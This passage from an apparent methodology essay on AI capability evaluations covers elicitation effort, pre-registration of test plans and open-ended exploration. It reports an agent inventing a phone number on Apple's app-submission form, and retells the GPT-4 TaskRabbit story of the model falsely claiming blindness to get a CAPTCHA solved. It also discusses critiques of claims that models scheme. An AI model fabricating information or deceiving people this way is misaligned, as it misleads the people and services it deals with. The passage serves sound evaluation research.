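METR points out that no one can prove that there isn't a better elicitation technique, so a team has to decide when it can reasonably stop looking. One option is to match what the people it is worried about could do. AISI considers how skilled different malicious users are at elicitation, how much they know about the subject and how much computing power they can afford. If the developer is about to publish the weights, the team should fine-tune the model, because outsiders will be able to.

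Another answer is to stop when more effort no longer improves the score. In METR's test of Claude Code, Opus 4.5's score was still rising as the 8 million tokens ran out, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million. The preliminary result of the repeat was barely different, and METR concluded that the budget probably wasn't a big factor. The check was sensible but covered only the budget. Astra's results show why a team should also vary the scaffold, especially how it handles memory, before concluding that more effort won't improve the model's score.

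A team can also add a safety margin. Davidson and colleagues suggest applying safeguards at a capability level below the one considered dangerous, to allow for later improvements. If a score of 50 per cent were considered dangerous and further elicitation usually added 8 points, as in METR's 2024 experiment, the safeguards would start at 42 per cent. The right margin is hard to know. Eight points would have been far too few for Astra on the Standard scaffold, where changing the memory added more than 35.

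For most teams, a reasonable minimum is to fix every spurious failure, test at least two quite different scaffolds, and raise the budget until the score stops improving or the team runs out of money. The team should then give a second group a few days to beat the score. This last step costs the most, but it is the only one that directly tests whether the first team missed something easy.

### Whether to give every model the same effort

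Evaluators can treat models equally in several ways, such as giving them the same inference budget or the same prompts. *CT0* (2026), which presents a model for cybersecurity work, argues for a fixed and published inference budget. A score from many long attempts should not appear on the same chart as a score from one short attempt, because part of the gap comes from the budget. The paper accepts best-case scores as upper bounds for decisions about risk. The Frontier Model Forum recommends consistent prompts when developers compare a new model with an older one.

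The same scaffold can still suit one model better than another. METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so using only one scaffold would favour one of the models. Equal token limits don't guarantee equal spending, since developers charge different prices. Equal hours of work can also favour a model the evaluators already know well. In its 2024 experiment, METR developed its techniques mostly on GPT-4 and then applied them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and acknowledged that this may have exaggerated the gap between the two.

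The Network's guide separates producing answers from grading them. Graders and marking rules should always be the same for every model. How far to standardise prompts and settings depends on whether the evaluator wants to compare models under the same conditions or find out what each can do. For the second purpose, a fair rule would be to give each model the same number of development runs and researcher hours and let the setups differ.

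Publishing both kinds of score is best if the budget allows it, and ARC Prize now does this, labeling each clearly. A team that can afford only one should choose based on the decision the score will inform. A buyer choosing between two agents needs a score for each in the form the buyer would use. A developer that wants to show a new model is safe because it is weaker than an old one should put at least as much work into eliciting the new model as the old one, because less elicitation makes the new model look safer.

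## Writing the plan down and registering it before the test

An evaluator makes dozens of choices that can change the result, such as which failures to call spurious, when to stop tuning the scaffold and whether a refusal counts as a failure. Although each choice may be reasonable, evaluators who make them after seeing the scores can drift towards the options that give the result somebody hoped for, and a reader of the final report can't tell. Pre-registration guards against this because the evaluators record their question, method and planned analysis with a time stamp before they collect the data, and readers can later compare that record with the report.

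### Origins in medicine and psychology

Medicine adopted registration first, because drug companies gain from favourable trials and could once leave unfavourable ones unpublished. Most jurisdictions now require researchers to register the methods and analysis plans of clinical trials in advance, as Carro, Burnell and colleagues note in *PREP-Eval* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluations. The registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and has more than half a million entries, according to Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026).

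Psychology adopted preregistration later, partly because a prominent journal published a series of studies by a researcher named Bem that seemed to show people can see into the future. *Study preregistration* explains that critics blamed questionable research practices, then pointed out that much of mainstream psychology used similar methods. In 2015 a large collaboration repeated a set of published psychology studies. Statistically significant results were reported in 97 per cent of the originals but only 36 per cent of the repeats.

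Registration is supposed to prevent several practices, all of which have equivalents in AI evaluation:

- **P-hacking** is trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, give the example of a Cornell laboratory whose findings about eating habits influenced public policy. Investigators found that it had often reanalysed its data until an effect appeared, and journals retracted 18 of its papers. An AI evaluator can do the same with prompts and settings.
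- **HARKing**, short for hypothesising after the results are known, is presenting a pattern found in the data as something the researchers had predicted.
- **Selective reporting** is publishing the favourable outcomes and leaving out the rest. Carro and colleagues complain that recent reports from the largest AI developers give very little information about whether they ran other benchmarks and left them out.
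- **Optional stopping** is adding runs until the result looks convincing.

None of these requires dishonesty. Someone who tries a second prompt because the first "obviously didn't work", for example, may never think of it as a choice that affects the statistics.

### How good the evidence is

If registration stops researchers from forcing positive results, registered studies should have fewer of them, and three early comparisons in psychology found that they did. In one comparison, the share of positive results was 44 per cent in registered studies and 96 per cent in others. The shares were 48 and 66 per cent in another, and 64 and 79 per cent in a third. The third, *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (2019), also found much smaller effects in registered studies, with a median correlation of 0.16 compared with 0.36 in the others.

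These comparisons included registered reports, a stricter arrangement in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. This prevents the journal from favoring positive findings, so the comparisons can't show the effect of registration alone. Two of the comparisons also did not match the registered studies with similar unregistered ones.

van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, tried to fix both problems. They left out registered reports and paired 193 registered psychology studies with unregistered ones from the same year that cited similar literature. The share of positive results was 69 per cent in the registered studies and 68 per cent in the others. Effects were somewhat smaller in the registered studies, with a mean of 0.29 compared with 0.36, but the difference was not statistically significant.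 Vaccaro cites this study among the evidence that registered studies report smaller effects and more null results, which is not what it found.

The study doesn't show that registration is useless against p-hacking either. Given the 99 per cent interval around its main comparison, the true share for registered studies could be anywhere from roughly 55 to 79 per cent. Researchers also chose whether to register, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

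Registration had a clearer benefit for planning. The median sample was 216 people in registered studies and 116 in the others, and 55 per cent of registered studies based their sample size on a power analysis (a calculation of how much data a test needs), compared with 23 per cent of the others. In one of the earlier comparisons, 43 per cent of registered studies had a stopping rule, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The evidence from psychology therefore supports registration fairly well as a way to make people think before they collect data, and less well as a defence against bias. We can only guess whether either result carries over to AI evaluation, though planning the sample size would probably help evaluators if it helps psychologists.

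The study is also a good example of departing from a plan. Van den Akker and colleagues had registered 210 pairs but could use only 193, and they changed which hypotheses counted in the main comparison after realising that the registered version was unfair. They explained both changes and also reported the original analysis, which gave almost the same result.

### What AISI fixes in advance

In 2024, the UK's AISI said that approving its experiments and draft report before a model arrived "amounts to 'preregistration'". This saved time with the model, let everyone know what the report would look like, and gave research directors and outside advisers time to find mistakes. The details of AISI's approach may have changed since.

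The AISI plan has four parts:

- The background covers the literature and the risk models, which are accounts of how the ability could lead to harm.
- The methodology covers the tasks, baselines, scoring, analysis and presentation of results.
- The elicitation protocols set out how staff will tune prompts and tools and try to get round refusals once they have the model.
- The expected form of the results includes the claims and headline statements that the report might make.

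AISI deliberately leaves the final prompts, tools and settings open. A prompt that works well for one model can work badly for the next, so fixing the prompts before seeing the model risks underestimating what it can do. AISI registers how it will search for a good prompt, so it can adapt to the model without changing its definition of success.

AISI describes an internal approval process, not a public record, so outsiders can't compare the plan with the report. A team that drafts its headline in advance may also become attached to it. The team can reduce this risk by drafting one headline for each result that would lead to a different decision.

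### PREP-Eval's six phases

Carro and colleagues wrote PREP-Eval mainly for small and medium-sized teams that have no evaluation procedure of their own. They modelled it on CRISP-DM, a step-by-step guide to data-mining projects from the late 1990s. It has six phases:

1. **Goals and objectives.** The team states what the evaluation is for, then turns this into measurable objectives, and lists its resources, constraints and risks.
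2. **Evaluation design.** The team surveys the available methods, justifies its choice and specifies the analysis.
3. **Project plan.** The team writes a plan, collects comments and submits everything so far to a repository that time-stamps it.
4. **Data collection.** The team checks the set-up, runs pilots, collects the full data and cleans them.
5. **Data analysis.** The team explores the data, carries out the planned analysis and tests its assumptions.
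6. **Conclusions and review.** The team draws conclusions, reviews what went wrong and completes the registration with a final report that explains every deviation from the plan.

Carro and colleagues think many evaluations go wrong in the first phase, because teams ask what to measure without saying why. In one of their examples, an organisation is choosing between two face-recognition systems. The project's goal is to find out whether the new system is better, worse or no different. The technical objectives then list the measures of accuracy the team will use, and the groups of people and conditions, such as poor lighting, it will test. A team that skipped the goal could report high average accuracy and still not know which system to buy.

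The protocol allows teams to return to earlier phases. A team that finds no suitable benchmark in phase 2 may need to rethink its goals, and a pilot in phase 4 may reveal a fault in the plan. If the team makes such changes after registration, it has to report them as deviations. Because pilots come after registration, readers can see what the team believed before it ran anything, but they should expect most plans to change a little.

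Carro and colleagues acknowledge that PREP-Eval says little about building new tasks or about how to turn a result into a decision to release a model. The second omission matters a lot for capability thresholds, so a team using the protocol to test for one should add a line saying what it will do at each possible score. Carro and colleagues also consider the protocol a poor fit for very short deadlines, purely exploratory work and routine tests with settled methods.

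Registering a plan saves time if the team finishes writing it before the model arrives, but takes extra time if the team has to start on the day it gets access. This explains the apparent conflict between the warning about deadlines and AISI's practice of registering plans because its deadlines are short.

### Vaccaro's template

Vaccaro designed her template for experiments that treat AI agents much as psychologists treat human participants, for example by having them negotiate or play economic games. It is more specific about the model than PREP-Eval is. Researchers using it report the exact version of the model, the settings, the limits on tokens and retries, and the full text of every prompt, because small changes in wording can change behaviour. If another model will grade the answers, they also report its version and prompt. If they use a model through a provider's interface, they add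 the date of access, since providers sometimes change a model without changing its name.

The most useful addition to the plan is the pilot history, which records how many prompts the researchers tried, which models they tested during development and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying 15 prompts before choosing one isn't necessarily wrong, but readers need the number to judge how much luck contributed to the chosen prompt's score.

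Researchers also set exclusion rules beforehand, deciding whether to drop, retry or count refused or garbled answers, because once they have seen the results it is easy to pick whichever option helps their case. If they plan to check a finding on several models or prompts, they list them all in the plan and report the result for each. Vaccaro points out that a finding that holds on all three models tested is much stronger evidence than one that holds on three out of six.

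Some choices have to wait for pilot data, so the template allows staged decision rules, which limit researchers to responses they wrote down in advance. In Vaccaro's example, if pilot accuracy is below 20 per cent, the researchers will lengthen the context by 500 tokens, and if it is above 90 per cent, they will switch to harder items from a backup set. At the end of the template, researchers attest that they have not yet begun collecting data.

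Vaccaro wants prompts fixed word for word, while AISI leaves them open. A team evaluating capabilities can do both by time-stamping its plan twice. It first registers how it will search for a good setup. After the search, it freezes the best-performing prompt, scaffold and settings, and time-stamps them before anyone runs a test task.

### A simulation of 2,430 experiments

To show how much the choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Somebody who has just been asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres will usually guess a greater length than somebody asked about 500. She combined nine models from three families, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers:

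9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions of the experiment

For each version she computed an index that is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if it pulls the estimate towards itself. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' results ranged from below zero, meaning the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1. A researcher could therefore pick defensible versions that show human-like anchoring, or equally defensible ones that show none. The researcher could even pick three models from different families that agree, and present their agreement as a check on the finding.

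The range is wider than it would be in most real studies because each version used only one question. A careful researcher would average over all five, which would remove some of the extremes. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and makes no claim about whether language models show anchoring.

It also concerned a behavioural bias, so its relevance to capability tests needs an argument. A capability test usually has right answers, and no prompt will make a model fix a bug that it can't fix. Researchers can also legitimately search for the prompt with the highest score when eliciting a capability, but not for the prompt with the most anchoring when measuring anchoring. Vaccaro considers traditional benchmarks safer because their fixed questions and standard measures leave researchers less discretion.

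Evaluators make many more choices in an agent evaluation than in a traditional benchmark, including the scaffold, the budget, the number of attempts, the treatment of refusals and the rule for partial credit. These choices can change the score a lot. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored very differently on two scaffolds. Developers may be tempted to push scores down as well as up, because one that wants its model to look harmless can get a low score by doing too little elicitation. Registration in psychology mostly limits how many analyses researchers may try, but for a dangerous capability it should also commit evaluators to a minimum amount of elicitation.

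### A filled-in registration

Suppose the charity with the calendar library wants to test a newly announced model. It has already used its earlier 60 test reports and 40 development reports, so they can now only be development tasks. The charity keeps its bar at 80 per cent, and will register and run its test for back doors separately. The registration for bug repairs might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
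|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the agent may publish repairs without a person's approval |
| Claim | Given the code, one bug report, a command line and $20, the agent makes a repair that experienced maintainers would accept for more than 80 per cent of reports to small libraries that read data files. This is a rate claim. |
| Work so far | The team tested an older model on 100 reports, using two scaffolds and nine prompts. It has not used the new model. No model has attempted the test tasks. |
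| Model | The exact version named in the provider's documentation, through the public interface, with the usual safeguards on, because the charity will use it that way |
| Tasks | Development: the 100 old reports. Test: 200 new reports, one from each of 200 libraries. Two engineers have solved each one. A colleague outside the team keeps them until the setup is final. |
| Inference budget | $20 and one attempt per report |
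| Elicitation search | The team will try both scaffolds with at least three prompts each, on 25 development reports at a time. It will read every failed transcript and fix every spurious failure. It will then run the best two setups on all 100 reports and keep the one that solves more. |
| Stopping rule | The search lasts at least 40 hours. After that it ends when three changes in a row bring no gain, or at 80 hours or $12,000 at the latest. |
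| Freezing the setup | The team will time-stamp the final prompt, scaffold and settings before it receives the test tasks. |
| Scoring | A repair succeeds if it passes the hidden tests and at least two of three maintainers accept it. They will see it mixed with repairs by people, without being told which is which. |
| Exclusions | If the computer or the provider's service fails, the team will restart the run, up to twice. Refusals and runs that use up their budget count as failures. Two engineers who have not seen the agent's work may remove a faulty task. If more than ten tasks drop out for any reason, the team will not claim a confirmatory result. |
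| Analysis | The share of successes with a 95 per cent Wilson interval. All other analyses, such as success by type of bug, are exploratory. |
| Threshold | The claim holds if the whole interval is above 80 per cent, which takes 172 successes out of 200. The charity will then go on to the test for back doors. With 120 to 171 successes, a person will approve each new version. With fewer, the charity will look for volunteers. |
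| Permitted deviations | If the provider withdraws the model, the team will start again with its replacement and report both sets of results. It may correct the scoring software if it then rescores every run. It will date and explain any other change and report the result with and without it. |

The team can calculate how many test reports it needs before it runs anything. With 200 reports, an agent whose true success rate is 90 per cent will pass about 97 per cent of the time. An agent with a true rate of 85 per cent will pass only about 39 per cent of the time, even though it should pass. The charity can accept that, because the consequence is that a person keeps approving new versions. If it couldn't, it would need more reports.

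Without the plan's rule on refusals, the team could decide afterwards that a refusal "wasn't really a failure" and raise the agent's score by several points. The engineers who remove faulty tasks mustn't know how the agent did on them, or they would look harder for faults in the tasks it failed. The 40-hour minimum keeps the charity from rejecting a good agent after a cursory search.

For a dangerous ability, the same form works with a few changes. The developer would use a version of the model without refusals, allow a much larger budget and have a second team try to beat the first team's score. It would call the model below the threshold only if the whole uncertainty interval lay below it, so that a wide interval from too few tasks would lead to caution. The developer should also register what it will do if the result is unclear, since otherwise somebody will have to decide that in the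 week before a release.

### Registering in private

Publishing a plan that includes the tasks may put them in later models' training data, and publishing a detailed plan for testing biological or cyber abilities could help an attacker. Carro and colleagues therefore allow teams to register privately, or to share the plan only with a trusted outsider or a review board. Some public repositories also time-stamp a plan and keep it hidden until its owner releases it.

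*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, accepts the same compromise. At a minimum, developers state which results would have changed their conclusion. For example, a developer that concluded a model was safe after it did badly on some easy tests should say which scores would have led to the opposite conclusion. For full credit, developers also say whether they registered these interpretations beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

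Another option is to publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, which is a short code computed from the file. Nobody can reconstruct the plan from the hash, but anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash and confirm that the file hasn't changed. A team could still publish hashes of ten different plans and later reveal only the one that fits the results. A third party that holds the plans can prevent this by counting them, and it can also check that each plan is specific enough to be worth registering.

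Most plans don't need to be entirely secret. The charity could publish its claim, threshold, exclusions and analysis, and seal only the 200 reports. An institute testing for dangerous abilities could often do something similar, although a description of the threshold may itself be sensitive.

### Objections and replies

The best-known objection, that a fixed plan prevents discovery, needs a discussion of its own. Vaccaro answers several others.

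**Cheap reruns don't make registration pointless.** Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that registration suits expensive experiments, and that when one costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that low cost strengthens the case for registration, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions without anyone noticing. Literature reviews also cost almost nothing to redo, and researchers now widely register them. The reply is convincing for simple prompts. Agent runs often cost too much for the objection to apply. Few readers will spend as much as ARC Prize did on GPT-6 Astra to see whether a score holds up.

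A researcher can game registration by trying different versions of a study first, then registering the one that worked. To guard against this, Vaccaro relies on the pilot history and shared raw outputs, but accepts that a dishonest researcher can still lie. Carro and colleagues add that reviewers can ask for changes to a registered plan, which are awkward to make if the study is already over.

A stronger remedy, proposed by Thomas and colleagues, is to register a plan for a model that hasn't been released yet. Their study is about researchers using language models to label data, rather than about capability tests. In one task, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and presumably none were. In the other, models compared pairs of food diaries and judged whether people ate less on the second day, which was true about half the time. Thomas and colleagues tried 11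 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and counted a result as hacked if it was at least three percentage points too high. When they tried each combination that gave a hacked result on the next model to be released, the false effect disappeared in 17 of 23 cases in the first task and 32 of 44 in the second. They also registered a plan of their own on 25 March 2026 and tested it on Grok 4.20, which came out six days later. Six of the seven combinations that had given hacked results on the previous model did not do so on Grok 4.20.

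In the diary task, 44 of the 184 valid results were hacked, or 24 per cent. Among combinations that had just produced a hacked result, the next model produced another one 27 per cent of the time. Most of those false effects were therefore probably luck, and any fresh data would have removed them. Only two of the 44 reached the 59 per cent that Thomas and colleagues say a significance test would have needed. In the peer-review task, the overall rate was 12 per cent and the rate after a hacked result was 26 per cent, which suggests that some combinations biased several models in a row. Registering the plan for the next model therefore protects well against luck but only partly against a bias that persists across models.

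The idea still suits capability evaluation. Government testers who write their plans before a developer hands over a model already do something similar, and the average wait for a new model in the study was only about two weeks. But testers should not reuse the old model's prompts unchanged, because a prompt that fails to mislead the next model may also fail to bring out its ability.

The objection that registration favours significance tests seems to be mostly about the forms that psychologists use. Many evaluators want an estimate or a prediction and have no hypothesis to reject. Vaccaro replies that they can register those too, along with the measure of error, how they will hold back data and the threshold for a decision. The charity's registration contains no p-value.

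**Any single specification is arbitrary.** A registered plan with one prompt and one scaffold tests only one of thousands of possible combinations. Vaccaro acknowledges this and suggests registering a set of combinations and a rule for summarising their results, such as the average or the worst case. The right rule depends on the claim. A buyer who wants to know how an agent will perform with ordinary users' prompts should average over many such prompts. A team worried about a skilled attacker should report the best setup's score on fresh tasks, since an attacker won't use the average prompt.

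Sharing code does not replace registering a plan. AI researchers already share code that anyone can rerun, but the code for the final experiment reproduces only that experiment. If a team tried 40 scaffolds and published the one that worked, a reader who runs the published code will get the published score but learn nothing about the other 39. Vaccaro adds that busy reviewers rarely test alternatives, whereas the original team already knows what it tried. Sharing code is still worth doing for other reasons, such as finding bugs in the scoring.

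Another objection is that writing and registering a plan takes a lot of work. Carro and colleagues reply that the team would have to do much of it later anyway, and that it is better to discover a shortage of tasks before paying for the runs. A team's first registration will probably still take days.

### Who does it

Registration is still more often recommended than practised. STREAM rewards it, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting scheme unrelated to Jo and Wilson's one-page card, includes an item for it. That item concerns an earlier stage than most, since it covers whether an evaluation's developers published a verifiable, time-stamped plan before building it, including how they would select and reject tasks. Such a plan would help expose a benchmark designer who drops the questions that a favoured model gets wrong, which a registration written just before the runs would miss.

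There are few good examples in practice. AISI's is the clearest, though AISI described it two years ago and its plans were internal. *Frontier Lag* started from a pre-registered set of 112,303 research records, and Thomas and colleagues put their plan on a public site, but neither work was a capability evaluation. On their project page, *PREP-Eval v1.0*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues say that their manuscript is under review and that they plan to create a repository of sample evaluations. Five of the manuscript's six worked cases apply the protocol to studies that other people had already finished, and the sixth is hypothetical. The cases show that the forms can be filled in, but not that a team using them would reach better conclusions.

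Public registrations of capability tests therefore seem to be rare, although companies and governments may keep private ones that outsiders can't count. Developers could most easily start with the tests they repeat for every new model. Carro and colleagues consider routine evaluations a poor fit for their full protocol because the methods are already settled. But settled methods also mean that most of the plan for the next model already exists, so a short registration takes almost no extra work. The developer would have to add the list of tests it will report and the scores at which it will act.

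## Whether fixed test plans miss abilities that open exploration finds

Suppose a plan fixes the prompt, the tools and the inference budget, and the model fails all 50 runs. By the formula for zero successes, its success rate in that setup is unlikely to be above 6 per cent. Critics of fixed plans accept this estimate but object that it does not apply to a different scaffold, a larger budget or a setup in which a person restarts the agent when a website blocks it.

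A plan can also leave out an ability that nobody thought to test. In its early work, AISI found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area was not enough to judge how much help the model would be in another. A team with no tasks in the second area gets no result there, but its report still looks complete. A team worried about its setup can plan a wider search for good ones, but it needs open exploration to find abilities it hasn't imagined.

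### The case for exploring

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, make the fullest case for open exploration. They want evaluators to run some open-world evaluations alongside their benchmarks. These are long, real tasks, judged mainly by reading what the agent did.

They argue that policymakers need early warning, and that the best case provides it because something an agent can do today only under favourable conditions may soon be common. An average over hundreds of runs measures typical performance instead. Best-case experiments are also expensive. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on one in which Claude agents wrote a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), and repeating it hundreds of times would be unaffordable.

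Exploring also makes spurious failures easier to deal with. An agent may run into a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep software out), a request limit or a faulty button. That run scores zero in a large automated test, but a person exploring with a single run can clear the obstacle and let the agent continue.

Kapoor and colleagues also think benchmarks can overestimate ability, because a task defined precisely enough to grade automatically can also be trained on. So they don't claim that exploration always finds more than a fixed test. In their survey of earlier open-world evaluations, agents did well on long coding tasks but were poor at using a computer screen by sight.

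### An app in the App Store

To try out the method, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the paperwork than the code, which meant watching whether the agent could obtain certificates, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and get the app through review. They used Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a scaffold that can operate a browser and keep working for days.

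The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, prepare the paperwork and submit it all. Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Development and submission accounted for $25 of that, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

People stepped in five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of these interventions to Apple's security rules, a required approval before release and a crash in OpenClaw. The fifth was the agent's own failure. It lost track of login details it already had, then recovered after asking for help.

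The transcript also showed behavior that nobody had set out to test. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up, and nobody noticed until later. Partway through the wait, it began handing the status checks to subagents and keeping shorter memory files, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. A pass-or-fail score would not have recorded either behavior. I think these two behaviors are better evidence for open exploration than the published app is, because a team could easily have planned a test of whether an agent can publish an app.

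The experiment was exploratory but partly planned. Kapoor and colleagues used publication as their main criterion of success and told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help. They also did two dry runs, stopping before submission, to find faults in the setup. Preparing the environment took about eight hours of work and another $50.

They are frank about the limits of the method:

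- A few runs can't rank models, because the same agent may vary more from run to run than two agents differ from each other.
- Once people are allowed to help, it is hard to say how much of the result is the agent's.
- The internet changes, so next year's repeat won't be comparable.
- A reader can overlook important behaviour in a transcript, which may run to hundreds of millions of tokens.

Apple also raised no serious objection, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would handle a rejection. Apple's approval is a loose standard, since it approved the app with a sound switch that does nothing. With one success in one run, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is 2.5 to 100 per cent. Estimating how many such apps Apple should expect will take many more runs.

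### What went wrong with ape language

Research on apes in the 1960s and 1970s shows the risk of relying on striking examples. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) uses this history to criticise claims that AI models are "scheming", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals people didn't intend. Because those claims are partly about what models tend to do, the paper's conclusions about scheming don't transfer to capability evaluation, but its argument about method does.

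Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as a child and taught her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs over the first few years. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which people took as evidence that she could combine words to name something new. But she may have been naming the water and then the bird. Nobody could tell, because researchers in the field recorded the most impressive signs without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

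The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, could use language, and he decided to document every exchange between Nim and the trainers. When he watched the videos, he saw that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim with the signs they expected. He also considered that Nim might have been signing more or less at random until he got food or tickles. One "sentence" of 16 signs consisted entirely of requests for an orange. The funding disappeared after Terrace published his results in 1979.

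An evaluator can make all of these mistakes in an afternoon. Rewording the prompt until the agent succeeds may give away part of the answer, as the trainers did. Reporting only the best run produces another anecdote like "water bird". Without a comparison, nobody knows whether the task required the ability.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that anecdotes are not enough, even when the worry is about the worst case. They compare a strange result to a tennis player calling a good serve out. We have to see whether it happens again to know whether the player is cheating or made a mistake. I think this is right about tendencies but only partly right about abilities. If a reliable radar gun once measures a player's serve at 200 kilometres an hour, the player can serve that fast, even if many other serves go into the net. Repeated measurements would show how often the player does it, and would help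 if anyone doubted the radar gun.

Summerfield and colleagues also accept that the analogy has a weak point. Unlike chimpanzees, AI models get better every few months, so if researchers wait for every possible control, a finding may be useless by the time it appears. The two sides agree more than they seem to, and two AISI researchers, Magda Dubois and Cozmin Ududec, co-wrote both papers. Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to record exactly when and why anyone helps the agent, and such a record would have shown much sooner that Nim's trainers were helping him.

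### When a check removes the ability

In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, which the model couldn't do. Outsiders can't check for further hints because the prompts and transcript aren't public. The model may well have thought of the lie, but the story isn't evidence that it could have planned and carried out the scheme alone.

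In mathematics, a literature search can serve as the check. Thomas Bloom's website lists the many hundreds of problems that Paul Erdős posed. Early on, mathematicians using ChatGPT found full solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open, and partial solutions to 11 more. ChatGPT had helped to locate solutions that already existed, so counting them as new would confuse a useful ability to search the literature with an ability to make mathematical discoveries.

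A control group can do the same to claims about people working with a model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to two groups, so that 77 had access to leading language models and the web, and 76 had access to only the web. In the group with the models, 69 per cent managed to grow human cells to the required standard, compared with 55 per cent in the web-only group. Without the second figure, the first could have caused alarm about what chatbots enable novices to do.

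### A null result and a later estimate

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The models therefore made no significant difference to the registered outcome.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and lower values, which would mean that the models did harm. The estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5 per cent. Participants with language models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

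A supporter of exploration could argue that the fixed plan missed a real effect. So few people completed the core tasks that the comparison had little chance of detecting one. If the models doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a one-sided test like the one in the trial would need about 250 people in each group to detect the increase 80 per cent of the time, more than three times as many as took part. The interval around the registered result ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so it doesn't rule out a large benefit.

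But the trial also shows why the plan was worth having. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, those with language models did significantly better at growing cells (80 compared with 62.5 per cent, p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues made eight comparisons, testing four individual tasks in two versions of the data. If these were independent and the models had no effect, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 34 per cent of the time. The comparisons overlap, so the true figure is probably lower, but not negligible. Without a registered outcome, a less careful team could have presented the cell-growing result as its main finding.

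I think the trial leaves a modest benefit plausible but unproven. The later analysis is most useful as a plan for the next trial, which could register the number of steps completed as its main outcome. A small pilot might have led to the same choice earlier, because at the web-only group's completion rate, 20 novices would have produced only one or two finishers.

The plan didn't restrict how participants used the models. They could write any prompt and switch between models from three developers, and the models ran without their safety classifiers. Participants struggled with one of the tasks partly because the models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and materials, errors that a specialist might have spotted. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what experts could get out of the same models, which it wasn't meant to measure.

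### Two problems or five

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath Erdős gives a cleaner comparison, because Epoch AI ran the same model both inside and outside a fixed plan. Adamczewski and Bloom designed the benchmark partly in response to the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about the evidence on AI and open problems: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Outsiders also rarely learn how many attempts a developer made, what they cost or how much mathematicians helped.

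The plan allowed each model one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different versions of the agent, and the total rose to five. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that the second figure isn't a benchmark score. These are the five problems, over all attempts:

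| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | In the official score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | No |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | Yes |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | Yes |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | No |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | No |

The fixed plan's score left out three of the five solutions, one of them only because it exceeded the $300 cost limit. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered the runs at an older model's prices, which were about half as high. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 went on to between $545 and $572. During this official run, Astra disproved the conjecture in problem 1 at a cost of $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom applied the $300 limit afterwards and left that result out of the score.

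Problem 548 is more instructive because a lack of money can't explain why the official attempt failed. That attempt spent well over $500, while the successful one cost $363. Luck or the changes to the agent might explain the different results, but three attempts are too few to tell which. Solving Problem 571 cost $617, more than any official attempt spent.

The looser attempts did find more, but it isn't clear that exploration was the reason. A fixed plan with three attempts per problem, at up to $700 per attempt, could have produced all five solutions. If Astra has a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 70 per cent chance of solving it at least once in three attempts. The plan would have cost at most $142,800, while Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all its attempts.

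An earlier result is consistent with this. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on its hardest tier of mathematics problems, and each run solved six, with only four in common. Neither run was exploratory, but each missed two of the eight problems solved across both.

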